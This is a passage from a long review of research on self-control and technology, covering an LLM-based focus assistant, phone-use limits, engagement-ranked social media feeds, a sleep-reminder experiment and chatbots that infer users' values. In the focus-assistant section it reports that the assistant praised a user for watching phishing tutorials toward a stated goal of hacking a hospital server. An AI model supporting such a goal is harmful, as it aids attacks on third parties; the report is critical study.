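To test the detector, two of the researchers recorded themselves doing 50 tasks, such as planning a winter trip or studying Greek myths, across 14 applications and 32 websites. They stuck to the task each time. The team then cut pairs of recordings into segments, shuffled each pair's segments together and kept the intention from only one of the two recordings. Segments from the other recording became the off-task examples. This produced 350 mixed sessions, totaling about 77 hours.

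Without clarifying questions or corrections, the assistant classified 80.5% of moments correctly. Clarifying questions alone raised accuracy to 87.1%, corrections alone to 84.5%, and both together to 87.8%. With both, about 96% of the moments it flagged were off-task (precision 0.959), but it missed about a quarter of the off-task moments (recall 0.755).

The corrections in this test came from a simulated user who objected to every false alarm. No real person would be so diligent, and Choi and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound. However, corrections added less than one percentage point once the clarifying questions were in place, so a less diligent user would make little difference to the result.

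The labels are a bigger problem, because nobody in these recordings was distracted. Every segment shows a person deliberately doing a task. The researchers simulated distraction by swapping in the intention for a different task, and they tested whether the model detects the mismatch. It is easy to detect when someone shops for skincare instead of studying quantum mechanics, but real drift is often more gradual, from a lecture to a related video to a less related one. The swap can also produce wrong labels. One example pairs watching e-sports with an intention to study human–computer interaction, and the researchers point out that a student of interface design might have good reason to watch e-sports.

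They also checked the assistant on 1,320 moments from real use, 60 from each of 22 people who tried it for a week. Three of the researchers labelled each moment by majority vote. Accuracy was 0.899, but if people are on-task 90% of the time, a program that never flagged anything would do as well. Balanced accuracy, a more informative measure, was 0.815. It averages the share of off-task moments that the program flags and the share of on-task moments that it doesn't flag.

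Together, the two figures give a rough estimate of false alarms. If 100 out of 1,000 moments are off-task, which is close to the share the model found in the trial, the assistant would catch about 71 of them and wrongly flag about 72 of the other 900, so half of its flags would be wrong. If 200 were off-task, about a third would be wrong. A detector that looks very precise on a benchmark where over 40% of the moments are off-task can therefore still annoy someone who mostly does what she planned.

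The labellers saw the screen and the stated intention but didn't know what the user was thinking, so their labels test whether the model interprets a screen the way another person would.

### The three-week trial

The 22 participants were students and job seekers who said they were at least moderately prone to distraction. Each used three programs in random order, one week per program. One was the Intent Assistant. Another was a simple reminder that asked for an intention, kept it visible and repeated it every 25 minutes. The last program only recorded activity.

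The model classified 10.4% of users' time as off-task with the assistant and 16.6% with the simple reminder, a difference of nearly four minutes per hour. At the end of each session, users rated from 1 to 5 how well their activity had matched their intention. The average was 4.44 with the assistant and 4.23 with the reminder. Both differences were statistically significant but small compared with the variation between sessions.

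In a weekly questionnaire about concentration, also out of 5, the assistant scored 3.74, the reminder 3.34 and the recorder 2.90. So the reminder, which never responded to what was on the screen, showed about half of the assistant's improvement over the recorder. In interviews, 77% of participants said that typing an intention into the reminder itself helped them.

The off-task figures are somewhat suspect because the language model that triggered the nudges also measured the results. It may also have classified the two weeks differently. Nobody answered clarifying questions or made corrections during the reminder week, so the model probably had less information. Judging by the benchmark figures, it wrongly flags about 6% of on-task moments without those answers and corrections, compared with 2.5% with them, although it also misses more real distraction without them. If people behaved identically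 in both weeks and were off-task a tenth of the time, the measured rates would be about 11.4% for the reminder and 9.8% for the assistant. That would account for roughly a quarter of the difference in the trial, so most of it needs another explanation.

The users' own ratings are a partial check on the model's off-task estimates. Sessions with more estimated off-task time tended to get lower ratings, as expected, but the correlation was only −0.196, which means the two measures share about 4% of their variation. One reason may be that most ratings were near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to explain. The ratings also aren't independent of the assistant, because its messages had been praising people for their focus and participants knew that one of the three programs used AI.

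Users also commented on 161 individual judgements and marked 50 of them, or 31%, as wrong. This can't be taken as the error rate for the whole trial, because the comments came from 19 people in only 90 sessions, and they may have been more likely to respond when a message annoyed or impressed them ("you caught me"). Still, users are the best available source on what they were doing, and they disagreed with the model fairly often. The trial is decent evidence that the assistant helps people stick to the intention they typed, but the size of the effect is uncertain and nobody knows whether it lasts beyond a week.

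The assistant interfered with users' work more than the other two programs did. It scored 3.09 on a scale where 5 means no interference, while the other two scored 3.91. About half of the users raised privacy concerns. One turned the program off to make payments, and another felt uneasy when a reminder not to get distracted appeared during a private chat. The software masks names and phone numbers in the screenshots it stores, but it has to send data to an outside company's model. The screen may also show messages from people who never agreed to take part.

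### Rest, changed plans and harmful goals

The Intent Assistant judges activities against the student's stated intention, not against a list of worthy activities. If she types "rest while watching YouTube", it counts the videos as on-task and her work messages as a distraction. Ten of the 50 benchmark tasks were leisure, including watching stand-up comedy and reading a novel. This is an advantage over tools that only try to reduce screen time, because someone who takes a planned evening off has no gap between goal and choice.

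The program handles a sensible change of plan less well. Suppose that twenty minutes into studying, the student hears that her mother is ill and starts looking up trains. Her screen no longer matches her stated intention, so the nudges begin. She can end them by pressing Stop. But if she marks a nudge as wrong instead, the model tries to find how train times might serve her studies, because the correction step is designed for cases where the model misread the activity and has no way to record that her goal has changed.

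A tempted student can exploit the same step by marking a correct nudge as wrong, which may teach the assistant to accept football highlights as revision for the rest of the day. A screenshot also cannot show that her mind has wandered while the lecture plays, or that she has closed the laptop to work on paper.

The assistant takes the user's goal as given, even when the goal is harmful. When the researchers entered an intention to hack into a hospital server, it praised them for watching a tutorial on phishing emails. When they switched to a lesson on ethics, it nudged them back to the hacking. They had expected the underlying model to refuse, and suspect it didn't because it was asked to judge whether the activity matched the intention rather than to carry out the request. They propose a separate filter for harmful intentions, which seems sensible, though the assistant would then have to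 judge the user's goals as well as what is on the screen.

### Asking people while they are using their phones

Weakness of will means acting against one's own judgement at the time, and an intention typed an hour earlier doesn't show what that judgement is. In *To Stop or Not to Stop*, Zheng and Choe (2026) asked people for their judgement while they were using their phones. An app interrupted 37 Android users up to 16 times a day, for at least two weeks, and had them rate whether they should stop or continue, from 1 (stop) to 10 (continue). It then measured how long they kept using the phone.

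Of 5,772 answers, 28.3% leaned towards stopping. In about half of those cases, or 14.9% of all answers, the person was still on the phone more than five minutes later. That share is not a good measure of lost self-control, because about half of the people who leaned towards continuing also went on for more than five minutes. By this measure, people's answers made almost no difference to what they did.

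Interviews with 19 of the participants help explain why. People who said "continue" usually meant they wanted to finish something, and many finished within a minute or two. Those who said "stop" but went on did so for various reasons. One woman had misjudged the time and was shocked to see that she had used her phone for half an hour longer than she intended. A man with insomnia used his phone to calm his anxiety about sleeping, and said that this was "not ideal, but it's good enough for now", which sounds more like a considered compromise than a lapse. Others said they were deliberately relaxing after work.

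The 14.9% is therefore better read as an upper limit on weakness of will in this group. The group was also unusual, because everyone in it had said they wanted to cut down and the researchers excluded five people who almost always answered "continue". Zheng and Choe then trained models to predict the gap in real time, so that a future tool could intervene only when someone wants to stop and probably won't, but they have not yet tested such a tool.

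*MindShift* (2023) describes an earlier language-model tool that did try to influence people. The phone app writes persuasive messages tailored to a user's goals, surroundings and state of mind (bored, stressed or carrying on out of inertia). In a five-week experiment with 25 people, the researchers compared it with fixed reminders and with a version that ignored states of mind. They report that it cut phone use by 7.4 to 9.8% and that people accepted its interventions more often. However, tailoring a message to someone's stress could become manipulative if the message exploits their mood and tells them nothing useful.

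Much cruder tools can also be effective. A literature review in *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a six-week experiment with 280 people who used One Sec, an app that makes them wait briefly before another app opens and lets them cancel. They opened the apps 57% less often. One Sec needs no information about why someone is reaching for the phone, and it delays a person with a good reason by only a few seconds. The same review reports that full lockouts work better than notifications but frustrate people.

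### What self-imposed limits reveal

A phone lockout that someone chooses for herself is a commitment device. If she sets one without being paid to, she probably expects to have urges later that she would rather not act on. A person who always did what she had planned would gain nothing from the limit and might find it inconvenient.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, measured how common this is. In the spring of 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements that didn't mention phones or social media. Over 12 weeks, they tracked use of apps that people find tempting: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A random 60% of participants could set daily time limits for each app on their phone that took effect the next day. Some of them could "snooze" a limit after a delay of up to 20 minutes, and others could not snooze.

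Nobody paid them to set limits, yet in the final three weeks 78% had limits tight enough to have restricted their earlier use. Their use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, compared with people who had no access to limits. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

The economists' model treats temptation as extra value that appears only in the moment. When a person plans ahead, she values x hours of use at u(x), but when the time comes, she chooses as if the value were u(x) + γx, where γ (gamma) is the strength of the temptation. The strength she expects, γ̃, may differ. If γ̃ is zero, she is naive and sees no use for a limit. If it equals γ, she foresees the temptation exactly. People's demand for limits implies that γ̃ is above zero. But those without limits or payments used the apps for about 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted,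 even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. This suggests that γ̃ is a little below γ.

Another part of the experiment allows a rough estimate of temptation in dollars. For three weeks, a random quarter of participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, and they cut 56 minutes a day. Limits cut use by 22 minutes a day. If the reduction is proportional to the payment, temptation was worth about 22/56 of $2.50, or roughly $1 an hour. This estimate assumes that limits remove temptation entirely. It also ignores habit, which clearly mattered, because people who had been paid still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped.

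Limits did not hold people to their plans. The limits they set would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day across all apps, but the actual effect was much smaller, mainly because people snoozed them. A snooze may be a second lapse, or it may be a reasonable exception for a friend who needs to talk. An impulse should fade during a 20-minute wait more often than a good reason does, so comparing the different snooze delays might help distinguish lapses from exceptions. Allcott and colleagues varied the delay at random but left that analysis for another paper. About 12 minutes a day of the saved time moved to other apps on the phone.

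Participants kept their limits for weeks after the last survey, and those who set tighter ones also reported more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. Allcott's team argue from this that people weren't setting limits to please the researchers or because they were confused. This is fairly convincing, although the surveys walked people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and the team think the feature alone would have had a smaller effect. People with access to limits also said their phone use had moved closer to their ideal, but their overall well-being rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance.

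With habit included, the model implies that self-control problems cause 31% of the use of these apps, or 48 minutes a day. That estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how quickly habits fade, and the data come from volunteers in the first months of the pandemic. The Hamilton Project (2026), an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution, gives a figure of about one-third in its summary of a newer brief by the same economists, but the data are from the same 2020 experiment.

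Even a strict limit shows only that someone expects to lose control at some point, not that she lost it on a particular Sunday evening. The absence of a limit shows still less. Before the experiment offered any limits, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount. Some of them were presumably right, but others may have been as naive as the student who plans to study tomorrow.

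## Social media feeds that learn from clicks users do not endorse

The Intent Assistant starts from a sentence that the user typed, which social media feeds usually don't have. Feeds infer what people want from what people click, watch and reply to, and use that to choose what to show next.

### From clicks to an estimate of what people want

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe the feed on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The software represents each user's tastes as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which it calculates from her past engagement. When she swipes for more videos, it narrows billions of videos to a few million candidates. It predicts how long she would watch each one and how likely she is to like or share it, then combines the predictions into a score using weights that suit the company's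 business goals. It shows her the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos and uses her reactions to update her embedding. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day, watches 120 of them for at least five seconds and spends 1.8 hours on the app.

Twitter (now X) ranked posts in a similar way in 2023, using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting a post or staying on it for two minutes. The weight given to each prediction can matter as much as the prediction itself. According to *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

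Suppose a woman has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. She has a 2% chance of liking an insulting political post and a 3% chance of replying to it. If a like counts for 1 point and a reply for 27, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37 and the political post scores 0.02 + 0.81 = 0.83. The political post goes to the top of her feed, even if her reply would condemn it.

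Platforms occasionally survey users ("How interested are you in this post?") and offer buttons such as "Show less". At a workshop, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many companies already predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can make users more likely to stay. But people answer surveys far less often than they click, so engagement still has the most influence on ranking.

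### When longer sessions mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that this problem would remain even if platforms cared only about their users' happiness and not about the advertising that engagement sells. They compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has eaten nearly all of them. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine, but the guest was hoping someone would take the chips away.

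Kleinberg and his colleagues model each user as having an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each video, the impulsive side goes straight on to the next one with probability p, whatever the reflective side would prefer. They call p the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay. It stays interested after each video with probability q. Videos are worth v to it on average until it loses interest, and nothing after that. Watching each video also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.

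The expected benefit of a session to the reflective side, and its expected length in videos, are:

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the videos she watches while she is interested, and the second covers the ones she watches afterwards on impulse. The reflective side foresees both and doesn't open the app if the benefit would be negative.

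Take W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, so that her interest lasts for 10 videos on average and each is worth a net 0.5. If the platform changes only how moreish its videos are, she gets these results:

| Moreishness (p) | Average session (videos) | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

From the first row to the third, sessions get 40% longer and the benefit falls by 80%. In the last row, a session would leave her worse off by about 0.7, so she stops visiting. A platform that tracked only session length would see steady improvement until she suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people go "cold turkey", and note that those who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

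Suppose instead that the platform had kept p at 0 and offered videos that kept her interested for an average of 14 videos rather than 10. Sessions would again average 14 videos, but the benefit would be 7 instead of 1. We can't tell these two cases apart from session length, just as we can't tell whether a man was tempted from the fact that he bought a hundred doughnuts.

Engagement and benefit rise together when content gets better without becoming harder to resist. If content becomes both better and harder to resist, they can still rise together for a while. In the example, suppose that every increase of 0.1 in p also adds 0.04 to the value of each video. At p = 0.5, sessions have grown from 10 videos to 11 and the benefit has grown from 5 to 6. Beyond that point the benefit falls, to 4.2 at p = 0.8 and to zero at about p = 0.9, where sessions are longest. A company that kept adjusting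 its feed until sessions stopped growing would therefore leave its users with no benefit.

The model is theoretical and not backed by data, and Kleinberg and colleagues, like O'Donoghue and Rabin, choose to treat long-run preferences as the real ones. The model also assumes that users foresee their own impulses. A naive user, who does not, would keep opening the app even when it left her worse off. If Kleinberg and colleagues are right that a user's reflective side decides whether to visit, how often she comes back is better evidence of her long-run preferences than how long she stays, though plenty of people also open apps on impulse.

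### What Twitter's ranking chose and what users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether engagement and stated preferences differ on a real platform. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension, which collected the first 10 tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the 10 most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order, without having seen the ranked feed first. For each tweet, they said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also judged its leaning and whether it expressed hostility towards a political group.

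*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), the preprint of the audit, reports that tweets chosen by the engagement ranking were 0.24 standard deviations more partisan and 0.24 more hostile to the other side than the chronological tweets. The engagement-ranked tweets also left readers feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents and 0.08 better about their own side.

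When people rated tweets, they wanted those selected by the engagement ranking only 0.06 standard deviations more than the chronological ones, and for political tweets they did not prefer its selection. Yet earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the chronological feed.

People who follow angry accounts get angry tweets, so a researcher who saw only the feed might blame the algorithm for the user's own choice. Comparing the ranked tweets with the chronological ones deals with that problem. A separate audit, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), also found that Twitter amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets. But users might prefer the angrier tweets from the accounts they follow and have no way to ask for them. The audit by Milli's team is useful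 because it asked users about each tweet, which allowed the team to check this. For political tweets, users don't seem to prefer the angrier ones.

The ratings are still stated preferences, which people gave one tweet at a time, just after reading it. Some may have been embarrassed to admit that they enjoy arguments. Others might change their answers after thinking more calmly about how they want to spend an evening, so the audit doesn't directly measure what people would prefer on reflection.

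Milli and colleagues also worked out what each person would have seen if the feed had ranked the collected tweets by that person's own ratings. These feeds contained less anger, partisanship and hostility. However, hostility fell mainly because the feeds showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as under the engagement ranking. Ranking by people's own ratings could therefore make a feed more pleasant but also more one-sided. Nobody used these feeds, so the audit can't show how people would have behaved or what they would have posted in response.

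### Replies that the ranking treats as approval

The audit doesn't explain why people engage with posts they don't want. Temptation is one possibility, but the study by Epstein and colleagues suggests another. They collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label the values each post expressed, from a standard list of 19 that includes caring, tradition and personal security. They compared the values in the posts with those the users said they held.

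Posts from accounts that people followed tended to express the followers' own values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 (on a scale from −1 to 1). The values that X's algorithm amplified from among those posts had a slight negative correlation with the followers' values, at −0.15. The correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study that the researchers ran as a check, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive, so the overall mismatch may come mostly from Democrats.

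Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but replies did not, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues propose that people reply to argue with a post, and that the algorithm counts the reply as strong interest and shows them more posts of the same kind.

If that is right, many of these clicks involve no loss of self-control. Someone who replies to a cruel post because she thinks it deserves an answer may be acting on her considered judgement. The mistake is to treat her reply as a request for more such posts. But the evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers had only 961 engagement events from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65. They say the explanation still needs a causal test.

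### Feeds that people curate by hand

Researchers can also find out what people want from a feed by letting them build one. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) did this with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*.

The researchers first ran a survey in which participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided 10 coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they would like in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but while scrolling they had engaged about equally with high- and low-quality ones. The researchers counted a participant as having a gap if she engaged with a kind of low-quality post to which she gave at most one coin.

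In the interviews, participants picked one of three invented characters, such as a 24-year-old liberal activist or a 21-year-old conservative. They described a good feed for that person, then chose and ranked posts from a set of 15. The researchers compared these curated feeds with a feed that ranked the same posts by the engagement they had originally received. The curated feeds resembled this engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, by 0.67 standard deviations. They also put more trustworthy sources near the top and had a similar mix of political views.

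The curated feeds matched the engagement feed less closely than random feeds would. If participants had ignored popularity, their feeds should have matched it about as closely as random ones. They seem to have pushed down the posts that had attracted the most engagement, or at least the kind of posts that attract it.

However, the participants were choosing for characters rather than for themselves. The researchers did this so that people would feel less pressure to look good, but someone may want a friend to read fact-checkers and still want gossip for herself. The engagement feed wasn't personal either, because it reflected what a crowd of Facebook users had clicked. The study therefore compared what participants thought somebody else ought to see with what strangers had engaged with, which gives little evidence about whether any one participant's clicks differ from her own considered wishes.

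The study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers deliberately excluded the four people who had none. Those four were among only 38 people who had passed the other checks. The high proportion with a gap may be partly due to the study's design, since a single click during a hurried minute was apparently enough to count and the instructions told people to act on instinct. One participant described the problem in practice, getting a flood of similar posts after liking one conspiracy post.

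### Prompts to reflect while scrolling

Few people would curate every feed by hand. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension that asks people to reflect briefly while they watch YouTube Shorts. Users create preferences such as "See more: scientific fun facts" or "Avoid: video games". The extension sometimes asks whether the current video fits one of these preferences, and it suggests new ones. For example, if someone watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, it may offer to add gaming to their list of things to avoid.

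YouTube's recommender learns mainly from behaviour, so Compass has to turn these preferences into behaviour. When fewer than 6% of the videos in the past 48 hours match something the user wants more of, Compass searches for suitable videos in a background tab and imitates a person who watches and likes them. If this doesn't change the feed quickly enough, Compass inserts a matching video. It also removes videos that match anything on the avoid list.

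Barua and colleagues tested Compass with 15 people over 10 days. Eight used the full version, and seven used a simpler one that let them write down preferences but gave no prompts and imitated engagement only when they created a preference or pressed a button. Videos matching "see more" preferences made up 49.3% of the feed with Compass and 20.3% with the simpler version. People with Compass revised their preferences 11.5 times on average. The comparison group made one revision in total, and one of its members forgot that the program existed.

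This is reasonable evidence that prompts get people to say more about what they want and that imitated clicks can steer a commercial feed, but weaker evidence that people were better off. Participants felt more in control of their feeds, but their ratings of whether the time was well spent were not significantly higher. The sample was tiny, and the researchers recruited participants through personal connections.

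The trial also provides almost no evidence about temptation. People use avoid lists for the videos they watch against their better judgement. Both versions removed videos on the avoid list, so there was little reason to expect the two groups to differ there, and they didn't differ significantly. Most of the preferences people added were ordinary interests, such as New York restaurants or the history of the Beatles.

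### The cost of retraining a feed by hand

Without a tool like Compass, a user can still try to train the feed by refusing what she doesn't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes the burden this places on her. In one example, a user plays music while she works. Calm music is better for her, but she is a fan of a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening for longer. The service benefits from longer listening, so it recommends the singer unless she gives it a reason not to.

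In the model, her reflective side decides whether to start listening and her impulsive side determines how long she goes on. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her each time and the singer is worth 8. If she refuses the singer once, she gives up 8 that day, but the algorithm classifies her correctly and plays calm music from then on. She gains 2 on each later occasion compared with always accepting the singer.

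Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much she cares about the future. Let γ (gamma) be the weight she gives to each occasion relative to the one before. The later gains are worth 2γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 8 only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon of 1/(1 − γ), so she must look at least five occasions ahead. The general condition is that her horizon must exceed

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

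where r(b) is the value of what she really wants and r(a) is the value of the tempting alternative. If the singer were worth 9, she would need a horizon of 10. Users who look less far ahead accept the tempting item every time, and the algorithm continues to serve it.

This threshold applies when the algorithm has already inferred from other users' behaviour that most people like the singer. A user can steer it more easily if enough people on the platform are similar to her. The model also makes steering easier by assuming that she knows what each kind of music is worth to her and that the algorithm has a perfect model of her strategy, so that one refusal is enough. Retraining a real feed probably takes many more. The people with the most to gain from retraining a feed are also likely to find it hardest, because their short horizon is part of why they give in.

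Shirali finds that a small signal that takes some effort to send reduces the burden. The user might click a button that says "not what I want now" and then keep listening for some of the time. If the click lowers her utility by 1 and she listens to the singer for twice as long as to calm music, the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5. The click helps because it separates what she tells the algorithm from what she does with the song. But it works only if the algorithm uses it, and Barua and colleagues cite earlier research that found negative feedback on YouTube has limited effect.

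### The sleep-reminder experiment

The researchers in Compass steered the recommender on purpose, whereas the Chinese platform that Luo and colleagues studied accidentally steered its recommender in a campaign meant to help people sleep.

The platform persuaded 28 celebrities, including actors, singers and a pianist, to record videos of under 30 seconds. Each told the viewer, as a friend might, that it was late and time to go to bed. The company presented this as a public service, but it was also a randomised experiment. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, between 1 and 5 a.m., the software added a fixed bonus to the scores of these videos for a random 10% of users. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear but did not guarantee it. The bonus stopped after a user received one reminder, so the campaign changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos she saw that day.

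Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group and total use was 2.18% higher. Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the whole effect came from people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, their late-night use rose by about 93%.

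Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign, and then the difference became too small to detect. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. The campaign had no effect on people who never opened the app at night, or on live broadcasts, which the video ranking doesn't control. These checks make chance or a faulty comparison an unlikely explanation, but the effect is very large for one short clip, so it would be good for another platform to repeat the experiment.

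### How the recommender learned from the reminders

Luo and colleagues think the campaign made the software try something it would not have tried otherwise. If the embedding underestimates how much a user likes celebrity videos, the feed rarely includes any. She then has few chances to watch them, and the software gets too little evidence to correct its estimate.

The bonus breaks this cycle by putting a famous actor in her feed at two in the morning. She watches him to the end, and the software counts this as interest, although he is telling her to put the phone down. It revises its estimate of her tastes and, after the campaign ends, shows her more of what people with similar tastes watch. She finds the new feed more engaging and stays up later, which produces more data of the same kind. Luo's team call this forced exploration.

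The researchers couldn't look inside the recommender, so they tested the explanation by looking for the changes it predicted. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos in treated users' feeds rose by 3.9% relative to the control group and anime by 2.5%, while videos about books fell by 2.4%. In general, the categories that gained most were those that fans of celebrity videos had already been seeing. Treated users also became more likely to watch the videos they were shown in nearly every category.

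That pattern counts against some simpler explanations. If the reminders had worked only because they were new, their effect should have faded within days and wouldn't have changed how often people saw videos about books. If they had worked as advertisements for celebrities, people's interest should have risen mainly in celebrity videos and similar categories, but it rose about as much in others. Luo and colleagues admit that they can't fully rule out the possibility that people came to like the platform more in general.

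Other parts of the evidence are less convincing. Celebrity videos rose only from about 2.03% of the feed to 2.04%, which is odd if the software had mainly learned that people liked celebrities. The researchers also predicted that the feed would change most for people who had previously seen a moderate number of these videos. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant. Some of the shift towards games may be due to the time of day, which the software takes into account, because the campaign had moved more viewing into the night.

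Still, the feed seems to have changed for weeks after a single video, and forced exploration explains more of the results than the alternatives do. A recommender will probably learn from how users react to anything added to their feed, even if it was added to help them.

### A corrected estimate or a better-fed temptation

Luo and colleagues say the campaign corrected the software's misjudgment of users' "true preferences" and improved the match between people and videos. Their evidence is that people watched more. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against assuming that more watching means a better match. In their model, sessions get longer when videos become more valuable to the user's reflective side, but also when videos become harder to stop watching. Either change could explain a higher chance of watching each recommended video.

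The same figures also allow a less cheerful reading, in which the users already wanted to sleep and the campaign helped the software identify what would keep them awake. This reading has some support, because the company ran the reminders in the belief that late-night viewing makes people lose sleep. The result could have come about without anyone intending it, so it is awkward to call it manipulation. Both readings can also be true of one person, who may enjoy the new videos more than the old ones and still wish she had gone to bed.

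The increase was concentrated at night, and remained detectable at night after the effect on total use had faded. This is weak evidence of temptation, because if the software had discovered a taste that people endorse, we might expect the increase to appear during the day too. But some people may reasonably prefer to watch these videos late, when the house is quiet.

Luo and colleagues say that the effect on users' welfare is an open question. The platform had assigned users at random, so it could easily have answered much of this question by asking both groups the next morning whether they had gone to bed when they meant to and whether they were glad of the time they spent watching. If treated users watched more and were happier about it, that would support the correction reading, while if they watched more and regretted it more, that would support the temptation reading. Asking users in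 the early evening when they planned to stop would also help, because it would record a stated goal before the temptation began.

The platform could also have offered both groups an optional lock from 1 a.m. As with the phone limits that Allcott and colleagues studied, higher demand for the lock among treated users would suggest that the new feed was tempting them. Equal demand would be weak evidence either way, since some users may not recognize their own self-control problems. A third test would let treated users choose between their feed from before the campaign and their current one at midday.

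All of these tests would need individual results as well as averages. The same clip could lead a nurse coming off a late shift and a student with a nine o'clock exam to watch for an extra half hour, but perhaps only one of them would regret it.

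## Chatbots that infer a person's values from conversation

A feed learns mostly from clicks, but people tell chatbots about their jobs, their families and what annoyed them that day. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested how well a language model could infer people's values from a month of such conversations. A model that did this well could suggest what matters to someone who has never stated a goal, or detect that her description of herself doesn't match what she says she does.

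### A month of conversation and 57 questions

The researchers recruited the 20 participants, all in their twenties, from their own personal and professional networks. On average, each participant sent 159 messages over 24 days to a chatbot called Day. Day ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions to act as a close human friend who eats, sleeps and gets bored.

Those instructions didn't mention values, and Yun and colleagues say that values came up naturally. But before each session, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the person's earlier messages and wrote a strategy for Day. One version of its prompt included a question about the person's "core motivations, fears, values", so the conversations may have been less spontaneous than they look.

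For comparison, participants filled in a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as broad goals that guide a person's life across many situations. The questionnaire has 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each of 19 values. One description for tradition is of someone who thinks it is important to follow the customs of her family or religion. Participants rated each description from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their score on each value. Someone who averages 4 overall and 5 on tradition scores +1 for tradition.

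In a long interview, participants then saw a map the software had made from their chats. It showed about 110 topics per person, arranged around areas of life such as work and family, with the supporting messages attached. When asked whether the map represented their values accurately, participants gave it an average of 3.95 out of 5.

Participants next judged answers written in their place to five questions, including whether a thriving society depends more on community bonds or on individual freedom, and three that they would ask a possible new friend. They rated four unlabelled answers to each question from 1 to 6 for how much each sounded like them. Answers based on their chats averaged between 4.8 and 4.95, depending on the type of question, and answers based only on their questionnaire scores did nearly as well. Answers based on random values averaged about 3.5, and answers designed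 to be the person's opposite scored lowest. The ratings mix opinion with style, though, so an answer could score well just by copying how someone texts.

Finally, Gemini 2.5 Pro filled in the whole questionnaire as if it were the participant and gave its reasons for every score.

### How closely the model matched the questionnaire

The model gave the same score as the participant on 30.1% of the items, compared with about 17% for scores picked at random, and came within one point on 63.6%. Across the 19 values, the correlation between the model's scores and the participants' was about 0.58, which Yun and colleagues call moderate.

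These averages flatter the model, because a guesser who knew only what most people value would also do fairly well. Weighted kappa is a measure that corrects for this. It is 0 when two sets of ratings agree no more than chance would produce, given how often each score appears in each set, and 1 when they agree perfectly. Here are the results for five of the values:

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
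|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Wealth | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Independent thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

For independent thought, the model's scores were within one point of people's own ratings in three out of four cases, but they were almost no help in identifying who valued it more. Presumably nearly everyone claimed to value it and the model gave nearly everyone a high score. The average kappa across all 19 values is about 0.25.

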